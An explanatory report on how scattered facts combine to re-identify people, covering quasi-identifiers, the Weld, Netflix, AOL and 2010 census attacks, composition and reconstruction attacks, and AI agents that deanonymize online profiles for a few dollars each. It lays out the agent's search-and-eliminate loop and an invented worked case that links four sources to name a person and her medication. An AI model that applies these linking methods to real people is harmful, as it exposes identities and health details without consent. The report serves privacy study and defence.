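# AI agents that combine scattered facts: de-identification and compartmentalization under automated search and linking

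## Which protections rely on keeping facts apart?

Aggregation means combining separately held facts so that together they reveal something none of them reveals alone. Many ordinary protections for people and secrets rely on nobody making the effort to do this. Hospitals strip names from records before giving them to researchers. Government departments keep their databases apart. Officials release unclassified details one by one and judge each on its own.

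Lawmakers have worried about that assumption for some time. The Evidence Act, which the US Congress passed in 2018, pushes federal agencies to publish their data but directs them to consider that a data set may pose no risk "in isolation" and still pose one in combination with other available information. *De-Identifying Government Datasets* (Garfinkel, Near and colleagues, 2023), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that the Act includes this instruction twice, once for privacy and once for security.

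AI agents now do the searching and cross-checking that used to take a skilled person hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots), paid $1 to $4 for each online profile their agent investigated.

### The basic terms

De-identification removes or alters details in data so that nobody can readily tie the records to the people they describe. Re-identification ties a de-identified record, or an account under a made-up name, back to a particular person. People often de-identify data for legal reasons. Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining de-identification* that the law regulates data that identifies a person and largely exempts other data, so a shop's purchase log becomes much cheaper to store and sell once it stops counting as personal.

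A direct identifier, such as a full name or passport number, identifies a person by itself. A quasi-identifier does so only in combination with other details. Birth date and postcode are the usual examples, and Rijo adds job title and phone model. Deleting direct identifiers is easy, but it is hard to tell in advance which other details are quasi-identifiers and which are harmless, because that depends on who else is in the data. If a rural clinic holds the only local case of a rare condition, the diagnosis alone may identify the patient. Garfinkel and colleagues go further and hold that all information is potentially identifying.

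Auxiliary information is whatever an attacker knows or can look up from outside the protected data. Garfinkel and colleagues illustrate it with a hospital's list of test results, from which the hospital has deleted names and patient numbers but left the room and time of each test. Anyone who obtains a second list of rooms, times and names can join the two and restore every name. The publisher of the first list cannot know whether the second exists, so the NIST guide avoids the word "anonymization", which overstates the protection.

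Pseudonymous data carry a stable label in place of the real name. According to an international standard quoted in the *De-Identification Handbook*, the label's purpose is "dataset coherence", which means linking everything about one person without disclosing who that person is. Researchers need this to follow a patient across several visits. A forum username works in much the same way, although nobody designed it as a safeguard. The drawback is that anyone who identifies the person behind one item has identified the person behind every item under that label.

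Compartmentalization divides information among people, databases or systems so that none holds all of it. The word comes from the handling of official secrets, where NIST defines it as a grouping of information that controls access more finely than classification levels do. Even an officer with the highest clearance needs separate permission to open a compartment. Unlike de-identification, compartmentalization leaves records linked to the people they describe.

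An agent is an AI model that works toward a goal in a loop, choosing its own searches and tool calls and reading the results. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) describes agents similarly and stresses that they act without constant human intervention.

### Why separated facts stay harmless

Facts that would be harmful together stay harmless because the information needed to link them is missing, access to them is restricted, or combining them takes too much work. Each of these barriers fails in a different way, so it matters which one a protection relies on.

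If the linking information is missing, a searcher cannot tell from the available data that two facts concern the same person or project, however much effort they spend. For example, a table of blood pressures with no other columns cannot by itself identify a patient. This protection fails when new auxiliary information turns up, perhaps years later. The publisher can do little by then because, as Garfinkel and colleagues warn, agencies can rarely recall data once they have released it.

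Restricted access keeps a searcher from reaching one of the facts that could be linked. The barrier may be a password, a contract or a statute. It may also be physical. Some agencies, for example, let vetted researchers use sensitive files only inside a protected enclave, on computers with no outside connection. Theft and leaks can defeat these barriers, and someone always has permission to get past them.

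The remaining reason facts stay apart is that linking them takes more work than the answer is worth, even when all of them are public. Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that "the average person was never worth the effort of an investigation." This barrier is usually called practical obscurity, and courts have come to treat it as an interest worth protecting. Unlike a leak, a drop in the effort required exposes everyone at once.

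Agents most directly affect the resources needed to link facts. Lermen and colleagues say that the models in their study pick up signals a skilled investigator would also recognize, but change the resources needed to act on them. An agent cannot find a link that exists nowhere, and a web search does not give it access to a locked database.

It can be hard, though, to tell a missing link from one that takes too much work to find. Two sources may share no column, number or date, so a program that matches tables would find nothing. A person who read both in full might still notice the same employer, the same sick dog and the same holiday. Earlier attacks on de-identified data mostly needed structured records such as film ratings, while the models used by Lermen and colleagues work on raw posts. Some links that data holders counted as missing were already present in text that would have taken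 people too long to read.

### One invented case

Suppose a vet in a small coastal town leaves traces in four places. All the details here are made up.

| Source | What it holds | What keeps it harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital record in a published research file | Woman, born 1979, broken wrist, 14 March, takes lithium; no name or address | Missing link |
| Running app | Routes under a nickname, mostly starting from one street; visible to approved followers | Restricted access |
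| Professional register | Every vet's name, year of qualification and practice address; open to all | Cost |
| Forum account | Seven years of posts under a username, some of them rude about her employer | Cost |

The hospital record contains the sensitive fact, since lithium is a common treatment for bipolar disorder, but nothing in that row by itself identifies the patient. The running app reveals where she lives, but only to the dozen people she has given access. The register is public, and people accept this because its search form takes a name and returns one entry. Someone trying to get from a description to a name would have to call up thousands of entries. The forum is also public, but its clues are scattered over some nine hundred posts that are mostly about cattle.

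A former colleague who is still on her list of approved followers could search all four sources together. The forum posts mention that the writer qualified in 2004 and works with cattle on the coast, which fits six names in the register. In a March post, she complains that she fell on the sea wall ten kilometres into Saturday's run and has her wrist in plaster. The running app shows a run on Saturday 14 March that stops at the sea wall after ten kilometres, followed by seven weeks with no runs. The runner and the forum writer are therefore very probably the same woman. Her routes start in a town where only one of the six vets practises, which gives her name. An old post about her fortieth birthday in 2019 gives her birth year, and the hospital file has one woman born in 1979 who broke her wrist on 14 March.

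The searcher now has her name, her street, her opinion of her employer and her prescription, though no source gave a name together with a diagnosis. Linkage is matching records from two sources because they appear to describe the same person, and this case needed several such matches. The anonymity set is the group of people who fit what the searcher knows so far. Here it shrank from the whole register to six vets, then to one.

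The last match is also the least certain. The vet may have gone to a hospital outside the file, in which case the searcher has attributed a stranger's medicine to her, and she will have trouble disproving it. Rijo explains that a US hospital following the checklist in federal health privacy rules would have had to cut the date back to the year. A record with 1979, a wrist and 2026 might fit many women.

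None of the four holders did anything wrong. In *Beyond Disclosure*, a paper on privacy law, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) call harm of this type compositional, meaning that each step is lawful by itself, the harm needs every step, and the chain carries information out of the setting in which the person shared it. An auditor who examined the hospital, the app company and the register separately would pass all of them. In the paper's example, which has no hostile searcher, a cancer survivor tells a chatbot with a memory feature about a fear of relapse. National law entitles the survivor to keep the old diagnosis from insurers, but the same chatbot later helps with an insurance form and drafts answers that mention regular hospital follow-ups. The insurer's software then rates the applicant a higher risk.

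### What an agent does

The former colleague needed patience, some free evenings and a grudge, but an agent goes through the same steps routinely. It reads the starting material, here the forum posts, and notes what they state and imply. It then guesses who the writer might be, or at least where such a person would leave a trace, such as a register, a practice's staff page or a local newspaper. It searches, compares each candidate with its notes and rules out those that conflict with them. It uses any new details in the next search. The agent stops when one candidate fits well enough or the budget runs out, then names someone or declines to answer.

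*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) shows how simple a setup for re-identification can be. Each model received an interview transcript without names and was told to identify the interviewee. It could run up to ten web searches, with fifteen web addresses per search, and after the tenth it received an instruction to answer from the evidence it had. It could name candidates, each with a confidence label, or name nobody. Lermen and colleagues have a model condense a user's posts into a profile of stated and inferred facts before the search.

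Abstention, the option of declining to give a name, matters because if an agent always produces a name, a person has to check every one, which brings back much of the work the agent was meant to remove. An agent that abstains when unsure leaves a shorter list that someone can act on straight away. Agents' accuracy and their ability to judge their own certainty vary a great deal with the model and the material.

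### Three harms

NIST's glossary entry for *data aggregation* groups together three different kinds of damage. The combined data may be classified, may make anonymous entities identifiable, or may benefit an adversary.

One is naming an anonymous person. The searcher starts from a record or a pseudonymous account and ends with a name, as in the vet's case. Everything the person ever wrote under the pseudonym can then immediately be attributed to them.

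Compiling a profile of a named person works in the opposite direction, because the searcher starts with the name and gathers scattered facts about its owner. Open Rights Group's *A Taxonomy of Privacy* quotes a definition by the legal scholar Daniel Solove, who describes how bits and pieces "begin to form a portrait of a person" and can show things she did not expect others to learn. The agent that Paleka and colleagues built writes such a dossier from sources that anyone can query online. De-identification is of little use here because the searcher already has the name. The two harms can also occur together. A stalker who knows a woman's name may want to find the account under which she writes anonymously, and Lermen and colleagues count this kind of search as a separate type of attack.

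The remaining harm is inferring an institution's secret, which can happen without identifying anyone. A hospital that has told no one it will close its maternity ward may still have let three job adverts for midwives lapse, cancelled a tender for cots and filed a planning notice for the building. Each item is public and unremarkable on its own. Privacy law gives the hospital little protection, so it depends on staff not talking and on outsiders not reading tender notices.

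The protections against these harms differ. Anonymity in a data release depends mainly on a missing link between the records and named people, or on the publisher's belief that the link is missing. A named person's privacy in public sources depends almost entirely on the effort and expense of gathering the facts. Institutions protect the core of a secret with locks and compartments, and rely on obscurity for the details around it. If an AI agent can search widely for a few dollars a target, whether each protection still holds depends on what was actually keeping the facts apart: a missing link, the difficulty of gathering them, or a lock. The people who relied on these protections have seldom had to find out which it was.

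## How can facts that identify nobody identify someone together?

Each new fact about a person rules out everyone it does not fit. The searcher in the invented case narrowed a whole register to one vet this way. Simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many facts it takes to identify someone.

### Counting the people who still fit

Researchers use bits to measure how much a fact narrows down who someone could be. A fact provides one bit if it halves the number of people who fit, and two bits if it leaves a quarter of them. In general, a fact that fits a share p of the candidates provides log₂(1/p) bits. The United States has about 340 million people, and halving that number 28 times leaves between one and two, so singling out one person takes about 28.3 bits. Hayes (2014), in a column in *American Scientist*, gives 33 bits for the whole world.

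Knowing someone's sex gives one bit of information, and knowing their birthday without the year gives about 8.5. Bits from different facts add up if the facts are unrelated. Related facts add less. For example, learning that a woman is retired adds little if you already know she is 81. Suppose a woman lives in a ZIP code (an American postcode) with 10,000 residents whose birth dates are spread evenly over 80 years.

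| What the searcher learns | Bits gained | People who fit, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 340,000,000 |
| ZIP code | 15.1 | 10,000 |
| Sex | 1.0 | 5,000 |
| Year of birth | 6.3 | about 63 |
| Day and month of birth | 8.5 | 0.17, besides the woman herself |

These facts come to almost 31 bits, more than the 28.3 needed, yet they do not always identify one person, because people sometimes share a birth date. There are 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. The chance that none of the other 9,999 residents shares the woman's combination is (1 − 1/58,400)^9,999, or roughly 84%. So about 8,400 residents have a unique combination, and most of the other 1,600 share theirs with one other resident. For 99% of residents to be unique, there would have to be about 17 times as many combinations. Adding one more fact, such as occupation, often provides that many.

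### Why 87% became 63%

Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, estimated from the 1990 census that the combination of ZIP code, sex and full date of birth was unique for 87% of Americans. The figure became famous and influenced American rules on health data. Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, repeated the exercise and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000.

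Golle could not explain the gap because he lacked details of Sweeney's method, but he suspected the cause was the 1990 tables, which gave ages at ZIP level only in five-year groups. Much of the difference probably comes from her counting rule. She divided each ZIP code's residents into age bands and counted everyone in a band as unique if there were at least as many possible combinations of birth date and sex as people. The band from 19 to 24 has 6 × 365 × 2 = 4,380 combinations, so 4,000 people of that age in one ZIP code were all counted as unique. If birthdays fall at random, only about 40% of those 4,000 have a combination to themselves. The 87% figure is therefore the share of Americans who lived in bands with enough combinations for everyone to differ. The rule errs the other way in bands with more people than combinations, where she counted nobody as unique, but far fewer people lived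 in those.

Golle estimated how many people share their date of birth with nobody else of the same sex in their ZIP code. If n people in a ZIP code share a sex and a year of birth, the expected number with a birthday none of the others share is n × (364/365)^(n−1). That is about 19 people in a group of 20, but only about 127 in a group of 500.

Hayes also arrives at 87%, by assuming that 300 million people are spread evenly over 30,000 ZIP codes, but the agreement is a coincidence. Americans are concentrated in the larger ZIP codes, where more people share a birth date. For a ZIP code with 25,000 residents, the calculation used above for 10,000 gives a unique share of about 65%, close to Golle's national figure.

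A person's risk of being identified can differ greatly from the national average. Golle found that the risk is lowest around the age of 20 and climbs steeply after 50, since students, unlike old people, live among thousands of others their own age. A 21-year-old man whose address is Camp Pendleton, a Marine base in California, shares his ZIP code, sex and year of birth with 4,099 others. At the other extreme, Sweeney pointed to a ZIP code in Illinois where the census had counted two black women, so race and sex were nearly enough to identify either of them.

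Replacing the full date of birth with the year alone cuts the share of people Golle found to be unique from 63% to 0.2%. Even people who are not unique may be easy to find, however. County, sex and full date of birth single out 15% of Americans but leave 44% in a group of five or fewer, and a searcher with five candidates needs little more information to identify the right one.

### Films and places as identifiers

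Publishers can blur birth dates and postcodes because these are known to be risky, but film ratings seem harmless. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, published about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and offered $1 million for a better way of recommending films. It had removed all customer details, leaving only ratings and dates. Netflix told subscribers that they probably could not reliably find their own records even if they knew all their ratings, because it had released only a small sample and altered some of the data.

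Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed how facts that identify nobody separately can identify someone together. Their attacker knows some films the target has seen, roughly how much she liked them and roughly when she rated them, which a colleague might learn from a casual chat at work. A program then scores each of the 480,189 records in the Netflix Prize dataset by how well it matches those facts.

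A record gets points for each film it shares with the notes, and more points the closer its rating and date are to the ones in the notes. A date that is two weeks off still gets about 63% of the credit for an exact one. A film in the notes that is missing from the record adds no points, but it doesn't disqualify the record. The attack therefore tolerates mistakes, because the right record can still score highest even if the colleague misremembers a film.

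The program gives more weight to rare films, because a match on an obscure documentary rules out nearly everybody, unlike a match on a blockbuster that half the country may have seen. It divides each film's points by the logarithm of the number of subscribers who rated it, so a film that 100 people rated counts two and a half times as much as one that 100,000 rated.

The program then reports a match only if the gap between the best and second-best scores is more than 1.5 times the standard deviation of all the scores, a measure of how much they vary. Netflix had published records for only about an eighth of its subscribers, so the target would often be missing from the data, and a program that always named the best match would then name a stranger. To test this safeguard, Narayanan and Shmatikov ran the program on notes drawn from a record, then deleted the record and ran the program again.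 It usually found the record in the first run and usually reported no match in the second.

An attacker with eight film ratings for a subscriber, two of them completely wrong, and dates off by up to 14 days could single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%, and for the other 32% they narrowed the 480,189 records to about eight. Without any dates, six correct films out of eight were enough to single out 84% of subscribers if the films were outside the 500 most popular. Of all subscribers, 90% had rated at least five such films.

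A combination of films can identify a subscriber because hardly anyone's list resembles anyone else's. Even when Narayanan and Shmatikov ignored ratings and dates and compared only titles, most subscribers had no close match in the data set. The rule of k-anonymity, which requires each combination of quasi-identifiers to fit at least k records, also fails here, because any film might be a quasi-identifier and the publisher cannot predict which of a subscriber's films an attacker will know about.

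These percentages come from notes that the researchers made from the Netflix records themselves. To test the method with outside information, they took a few dozen users of the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), a website where people rate films publicly, often under their own names. Two of them matched a Netflix record, with gaps of 28 and 15 standard deviations, while nearly all the others had gaps of 2 or less. Nobody could confirm the matches, and the researchers called the test a proof of concept that did not show how many IMDb users an attacker could find. If the matches were right, one user's private ratings strongly hinted at his politics and religion in ways his public ones did not. Such a link is also permanent, so a linked person who later opens an account under a new name and talks about the same films risks exposure through the old data.

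Phone companies hold records that are even more distinctive. *No silver bullet* (Narayanan and Felten, 2014) cites a 2013 study by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues in which four random points, each a place and a time, singled out 95% of people's movement records. Two points were enough for more than half, and making the places and times coarser did very little to prevent this. The share varies with the population. According to *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research*, four points singled out nearly 75% in Shenzhen, possibly because phone users there make fewer calls and leave fewer traces. De Montjoye's group later extended its estimates to country-scale data in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*.

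A record can be unique without naming the person it describes. In a 2014 defence of de-identification, Ann Cavoukian and Daniel Castro objected that de Montjoye's team had not named anybody and that four points about a person are hard to get. Narayanan and Felten replied that two points will often be someone's home and workplace, which acquaintances know and data brokers sell.

### Three published data sets

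On 18 May 1996 William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, collapsed while receiving an honorary degree. The state commission that insured public employees had given researchers hospital records that left out names but included ZIP code, birth date and sex. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. The list gave the names and the same three details of 54,805 voters. In the usual account, by the law professor Paul Ohm, six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and only one of those men lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney sent Weld his diagnoses and prescriptions, and according to Hayes, Weld confirmed they were his.

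Ten years later, the internet company AOL published the searches of about 657,000 users, replacing each username with a fixed pseudonym but leaving the searches as people typed them. Each pseudonym linked all of one person's searches, and reporters from the *New York Times* identified one of the users. Her searches included her own name and the name of her town, which made the task much easier (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*). AOL's chief technology officer left, and the company dismissed the person responsible for the release and published no more data of this kind.

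In 2016 Australia's health department put medical billing records from 1984 to 2014 online for a tenth of the population, nearly 3 million people. Anyone could download them without registering (*Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off*, 2019). Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague found that a few mundane facts often singled out one patient's records, and that public information was enough to name some patients (*Health Data in an Open World*, 2017). Because the release covered only a sample, the known facts might have described someone outside it, but a related public data set let the researchers conclude with high confidence that some of their matches were correct. Making the records less precise made the attack gradually harder and the data much less useful. The health minister admitted that doctors could be identified but reportedly said that no patient information had been compromised.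 The attorney-general tried, without success, to make further re-identification a crime.

### How often does de-identification fail?

El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to 2010 and found fourteen attacks that re-identified people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, and 34% in attacks on health data. These averages mean little because the uncertainty runs from about 5% to 48% for all the attacks and from 0% to 74% for health data. Individual results range from one AOL user in 657,000 to 18 of 20 cancer patients, whom an expert witness named in a court case. The reviewers found no attack that had identified a large share of a large database. They also warned that unpublished attempts, successful or not, could shift the averages considerably.

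Only two of the fourteen attacks were on data that the publisher had de-identified to a recognized standard, and only one of those concerned health records. In that attack, a test for the US health department, a team of statisticians took about 15,000 records of Hispanic patients from one hospital system and de-identified them under Safe Harbor, the checklist in American health privacy rules. Safe Harbor requires removing eighteen kinds of detail, including names, all dates except the year, and most of the ZIP code. The team then bought commercial population data and looked for matches, which the hospital system checked. Two matches were correct, or 0.013% of the records. Even on very cautious assumptions about what an intruder might know, the risk stayed below 0.22%.

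Facts that identify nobody on their own can identify someone together mostly because combining them shrinks the group of people who match them all. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, calculated that under Safe Harbor Weld would have shared his sex, year of birth and shortened ZIP code with 7,299 other people, so the attack that made his case famous would have failed.

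But the test covered one group of patients, and the intruder had only a commercial database. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues later attacked records from an environmental health study that also met the standard. They correctly re-identified about 25% of the records in one subset, nearly two thousand times the health department's rate. Unlike Weld's attacker, they used more than demographic details. Safe Harbor lists the details that most often identify people, but a study can contain many others, so the health department's rate does not carry over to other data sets. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a 2025 paper, still uses that rate as evidence of low risk.

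Some of the disagreement is over what should count as failure. Deven McGraw, then a privacy official at the health department, said in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards* that the standard had never promised zero risk, only that the recipient was not reasonably likely to be able to identify someone. If a hospital released a million records, a re-identification rate of 0.013% would still mean about 130 patients identified.

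### The argument over Weld

Barth-Jones also doubted that the voter list had identified Weld. The list covered about 55% of Cambridge's roughly 99,000 residents, so an unregistered man could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code, and the hospital record might have been his. From a census count of 174 fifty-year-old men in the ZIP code, Barth-Jones estimated a 62% chance that no other man shared Weld's birthday. He concluded that news reports had made the match certain by giving the hospital, the date, the tests and the diagnosis.

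His 62% is probably too low, because the voter list had already ruled out the registered men. If about 35% were unregistered, his own estimate for the city's adults, some 60 men remained, and the chance that none of them had Weld's birthday is about 85%. An experiment on other people also found that most matches to a single voter were correct. Sweeney and two colleagues took 579 profiles that volunteers had posted with their genomes and matched 130 of them to a single voter each. Hayes recounts that the organizers confirmed at least 121 of the names, so the precision, the share of guesses that were right, was about 93%, although more than three-quarters of the profiles were left without a name.

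Narayanan and Felten responded to the criticism when Cavoukian and Castro repeated it. They argued that Sweeney did not need a complete list of residents, only one man's birth date, sex and ZIP code, which she could have found elsewhere if he had not been a voter. The hospital record also contained treatments and dates that an attacker could check against anything else known about him.

For an attacker who is after one chosen person, this is the better argument. Barth-Jones's own account shows how easily a few more public facts settled the identification. His objection has more force against someone trying to name everyone in a file of strangers, because that attacker would not know which of them had been in hospital. Even then newspapers can help, including with people who are not public figures. Sweeney's *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know* compared local news stories about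 accidents and illnesses with hospital records that Washington State was selling without names. She correctly matched 35 of 81 people in the stories, or 43%, after which the state restricted the data.

Narayanan and Felten objected more broadly that failure rates of this kind are close to meaningless. Cavoukian and Castro had counted the Netflix attack as two successes out of 480,189, although Narayanan and Shmatikov had expressly warned against using their IMDb test that way. Narayanan and Felten compared this to calling a car's lock safe because a demonstration video showed someone breaking into only one car.

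Estimates of re-identification risk can depend heavily on their assumptions. Before a $3 million contest to predict patients' hospital stays, El Emam's team de-identified the insurance claims that contestants would use and put the probability of re-identifying a patient at 0.84%. The team assumed, among other things, that an attacker would not know the order in which a patient's illnesses had occurred. The organizers asked Narayanan to attack the data, and he assumed that the attacker knew the year of each visit but not the month or day. He put the probability at up to 12.5%. His assumption seems at least as natural, since a neighbour who remembers a heart attack will usually remember whether it came before the broken arm. Still, Narayanan thought El Emam's team had done the job as well as anyone could have for a public release, and he found no large public source of hospital visits to match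 against the data.

El Emam and Arbuckle replied in *De-Identification* that nobody had claimed de-identification was a silver bullet. El Emam had a stake in the question because he had founded a de-identification company, and El Emam, Jonker and colleagues (2015) later added this to their review's declared interests in *Correction*. The evidence does support him on one point, that removing dates and postcodes stops the simplest attack, which matches demographic columns against a list of names. But Narayanan and Felten are right that this sets no upper limit on what a better-informed attacker could do.

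### What held the attackers back

Nearly all these attacks depended on tidy data that a computer could compare. Weld's attacker could join two tables because both had columns for birth date, sex and ZIP code, and the Netflix program needed film titles, ratings and dates. When IMDb users had commented on a film without giving it a score, Narayanan and Shmatikov could use only the fact that they had seen it. The AOL searches were ordinary text, which a table-matching program could do little with, so reporters had to read them and follow up the clues.

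Re-identifying people took less expertise than it seemed to. Eleven of the fourteen attacks in El Emam's review were by researchers who wanted to demonstrate or measure the risk and had no use for the patients' information. Narayanan and Felten thought that most attacks needed only programming and basic statistics. They gave the example of New York's records of some 173 million taxi trips, in which the city had disguised drivers and cabs with a simple scrambling formula. They wrote that undoing it would make a good undergraduate homework assignment.

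The hours of work required deterred people more reliably. Barth-Jones found it hard to imagine one intruder tracking down every man aged about fifty among the 35,000 residents of Weld's ZIP code to verify their birth dates. He also cites a study by Kathleen Benitez and Bradley Malin, who estimated that an attack using voter lists would cost from nothing to $17,000 per person re-identified, depending on the state. Sweeney had to extract the details from each newspaper story before she could look for a matching record, which few people would do for a stranger.

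An AI agent can do that kind of reading and checking. In Lermen and colleagues' study, it cost a few dollars per profile. Researchers have used such models to repeat both the Netflix and the AOL attacks.

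## Which statistical protections survive a stronger attacker?

A publisher cannot know how patient or well informed its readers will be, so it matters which assumptions about them each protection depends on. Statistical disclosure control covers the methods that statistical offices and other data holders use to publish data while limiting what it reveals about individuals. Most of these methods work only if the attacker lacks some outside fact, or lacks enough published figures to work out the rest. Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the output. It needs neither assumption, but it makes results less accurate and does not suit every kind of data.

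### Hiding in a group

A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it fits at least k records. Publishers usually achieve this by coarsening the data, for example by turning ZIP code 13012 into 130xx and an age of 28 into "under 30". They have to guess which columns an attacker might know, and that guess can be badly wrong, as it was with the Netflix ratings. They also assume that hiding which row belongs to a person hides what the row contains.

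*Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (Ganta, Kasiviswanathan and Smith, 2008) uses the example of two hypothetical hospitals in the same city to show what can go wrong.

| Release | ZIP code and age | Conditions in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 (k = 4) | 130xx, under 30 | AIDS, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| Hospital 1 (k = 4) | 130xx, 30 to 39 | Cancer (4) |
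| Hospital 1 (k = 4) | 130xx, 40 and over | Cancer, heart disease, viral infection (2) |
| Hospital 2 (k = 6) | 130xx, under 35 | AIDS, flu, tuberculosis (2), cancer (2) |
| Hospital 2 (k = 6) | 130xx, 35 and over | Cancer (3), tuberculosis, viral infection (2) |

Anyone who knows that a 35-year-old neighbour was a patient at Hospital 1 learns that he has cancer. They cannot tell which of the four rows is his, but all four list the same diagnosis.

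A stricter rule called l-diversity partly repairs this by requiring a mix of sensitive values in each group. In one version, the publisher calculates −Σ p log p for each group, where p is the share of the group with each condition, and checks that the result is at least log l. The largest l that a group satisfies is roughly its effective number of equally common conditions. That number is 1 for the cancer group, so the group fails for any l above 1. It is about 2.8 for Hospital 1's under-30 group, where half the patients have a viral infection.

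The other failure comes from combining both hospitals' tables. Alice's employer knows that she is 28, lives in ZIP code 13012 and has recently been to both hospitals. Hospital 1's table narrows her diagnosis to AIDS, heart disease or a viral infection, and Hospital 2's narrows it to AIDS, flu, tuberculosis or cancer. Only AIDS is on both lists, so her employer can infer that she has it. Ganta and colleagues call this a composition attack. It works here even though Hospital 2's group has an l-diversity of about 3.8. A further rule, t-closeness, requires the mix of diagnoses in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. Ganta and colleagues ran the attack on two census databases and found that all three rules were vulnerable.

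The attack works because the publisher leaves the diagnoses exact and the employer can tell which group Alice belongs to. Some methods blur the groups by replacing ages and postcodes with averages, but on census data the researchers still found the right group for about 70% of people by choosing the nearest average. They did not call this a flaw in the rules, whose designers never intended them for independent releases. But a hospital that relies on the rules would have to know about every other release covering its patients, including future ones.

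### Rebuilding a database from its totals

A publisher that withholds individual rows and releases only totals can still quickly expose personal information if the totals are exact. If a clinic reports how many of its staff have diabetes, and reports it again after one nurse leaves, the difference between the two counts shows whether she has it.

In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that adding small errors to a database's answers does not protect the data. Suppose a database holds one yes-or-no fact about each of n people. An attacker may ask how many people in any group have a yes, and the publisher may shift each answer by up to E. The attacker then looks for any list of yeses and noes that matches every answer to within E.

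That list has at most 4E mistakes. Suppose it wrongly marks m people as yes. For that group, the list gives a count of m, while the true count is 0. The published answer is within E of both, so m is at most 2E. By the same argument, the list wrongly marks at most 2E people as no. With 1,000 patients and published answers off by up to 10, the attacker gets at least 960 patients right.

This version needs an answer for every possible group, and 1,000 patients form about 10^301 groups. But Dinur and Nissim also showed that an efficient program can recover nearly the whole database if the errors stay well below the square root of n, the number of patients (here about 32). The program needs answers only for randomly chosen groups, and the number of groups grows only modestly faster than n. Publishers must therefore allow larger errors or answer fewer questions, whatever method they use.

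*Anonymization*, a review of the field, covers later work that extended the attack to the kinds of statistics agencies publish. In that work the attacker already knows everyone's full record except one sensitive detail, and few real attackers would know that much. The reviewers knew of only one such attack that had succeeded against real published statistics, which the US Census Bureau carried out on its own tables.

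### The attack on the 2010 census

After the 2010 census, the Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single blocks. Some of the country's 6.2 million inhabited blocks had only one resident. The main protection was swapping, which meant exchanging the locations of some households' records before making the tables. The Bureau considered individual records much riskier than tables, so it released only a 10% sample of them and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people.

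Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested whether an outsider could reconstruct individual records from the census tables. Most of them were current or former Census Bureau employees, and John Abowd had been its chief scientist when it adopted differential privacy, so they were also defending that decision.

The simplest case was a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table listed the resident's race as white, another listed a white man aged 25 to 29, and a third showed no Hispanic residents. Anyone could combine the three by hand into a full description that no single table contained. For larger blocks, the team wrote each published count as an equation about unknown records and used commercial software to find a set of records that satisfied all the equations. They used 34 of the 180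 sets of tables.

A solution can be wrong, so the team also calculated how much any two solutions for a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible. An outsider could therefore be certain, without seeing any confidential data, that the reconstructed records for those blocks matched the Bureau's swapped file, with most adult ages grouped into brackets. When the team left out two of the tables on race, the number of people in such blocks fell to 83 million, which shows how additional tables narrow the possibilities.

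The rebuilt records had no names, so the team matched them to lists of names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. In one Alabama block of 16 people, only one was a man aged 67 to 69. Anyone who knew his identity could learn that he had told the census he was white and not Hispanic, although 12 of the residents were black.

### Is it better than guessing?

The Bureau first announced that 46.48% of the rebuilt records matched real ones exactly, or 70.98% if the age could be a year off. These figures measure only how many records matched, before any names were attached. *Equitable differential privacy* incorrectly presents them as shares of the population re-identified.

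The historical demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that chance would do almost as well as the Census Bureau's reconstruction. Paul Francis describes their simulation in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022). They simulated blocks using the national mix of ages, sexes and block sizes, then filled the same blocks again at random and treated the result as the reconstruction. They assumed that it would get race and ethnicity right 78% of the time, because on average 78% of people belong to their block's majority group. About 41% of the records matched, compared with 45% in the Bureau's reconstruction.

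Ron Jarmin of the Census Bureau and colleagues replied in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) that the simulation really estimated how often a random block contains someone of a given age and sex. Abowd and colleagues added that the simulation counted one record as a match for several people.

The critics were right about the national totals, however. When Abowd's team used commercial lists of names, 41.2% of their matches were correct, while a program that gave everyone their block's majority race and ethnicity got 45.9%. The attack did better only for people who differ from their neighbours. In the exactly rebuilt blocks, 3.4 million people had a race or ethnicity outside the block's majority and were the only resident of their sex and age bracket. The attack was correct for 95% of them, while guessing the majority is always wrong. They were about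 1% of the population, and the attacker could have learned their answers only because the census had counted them.

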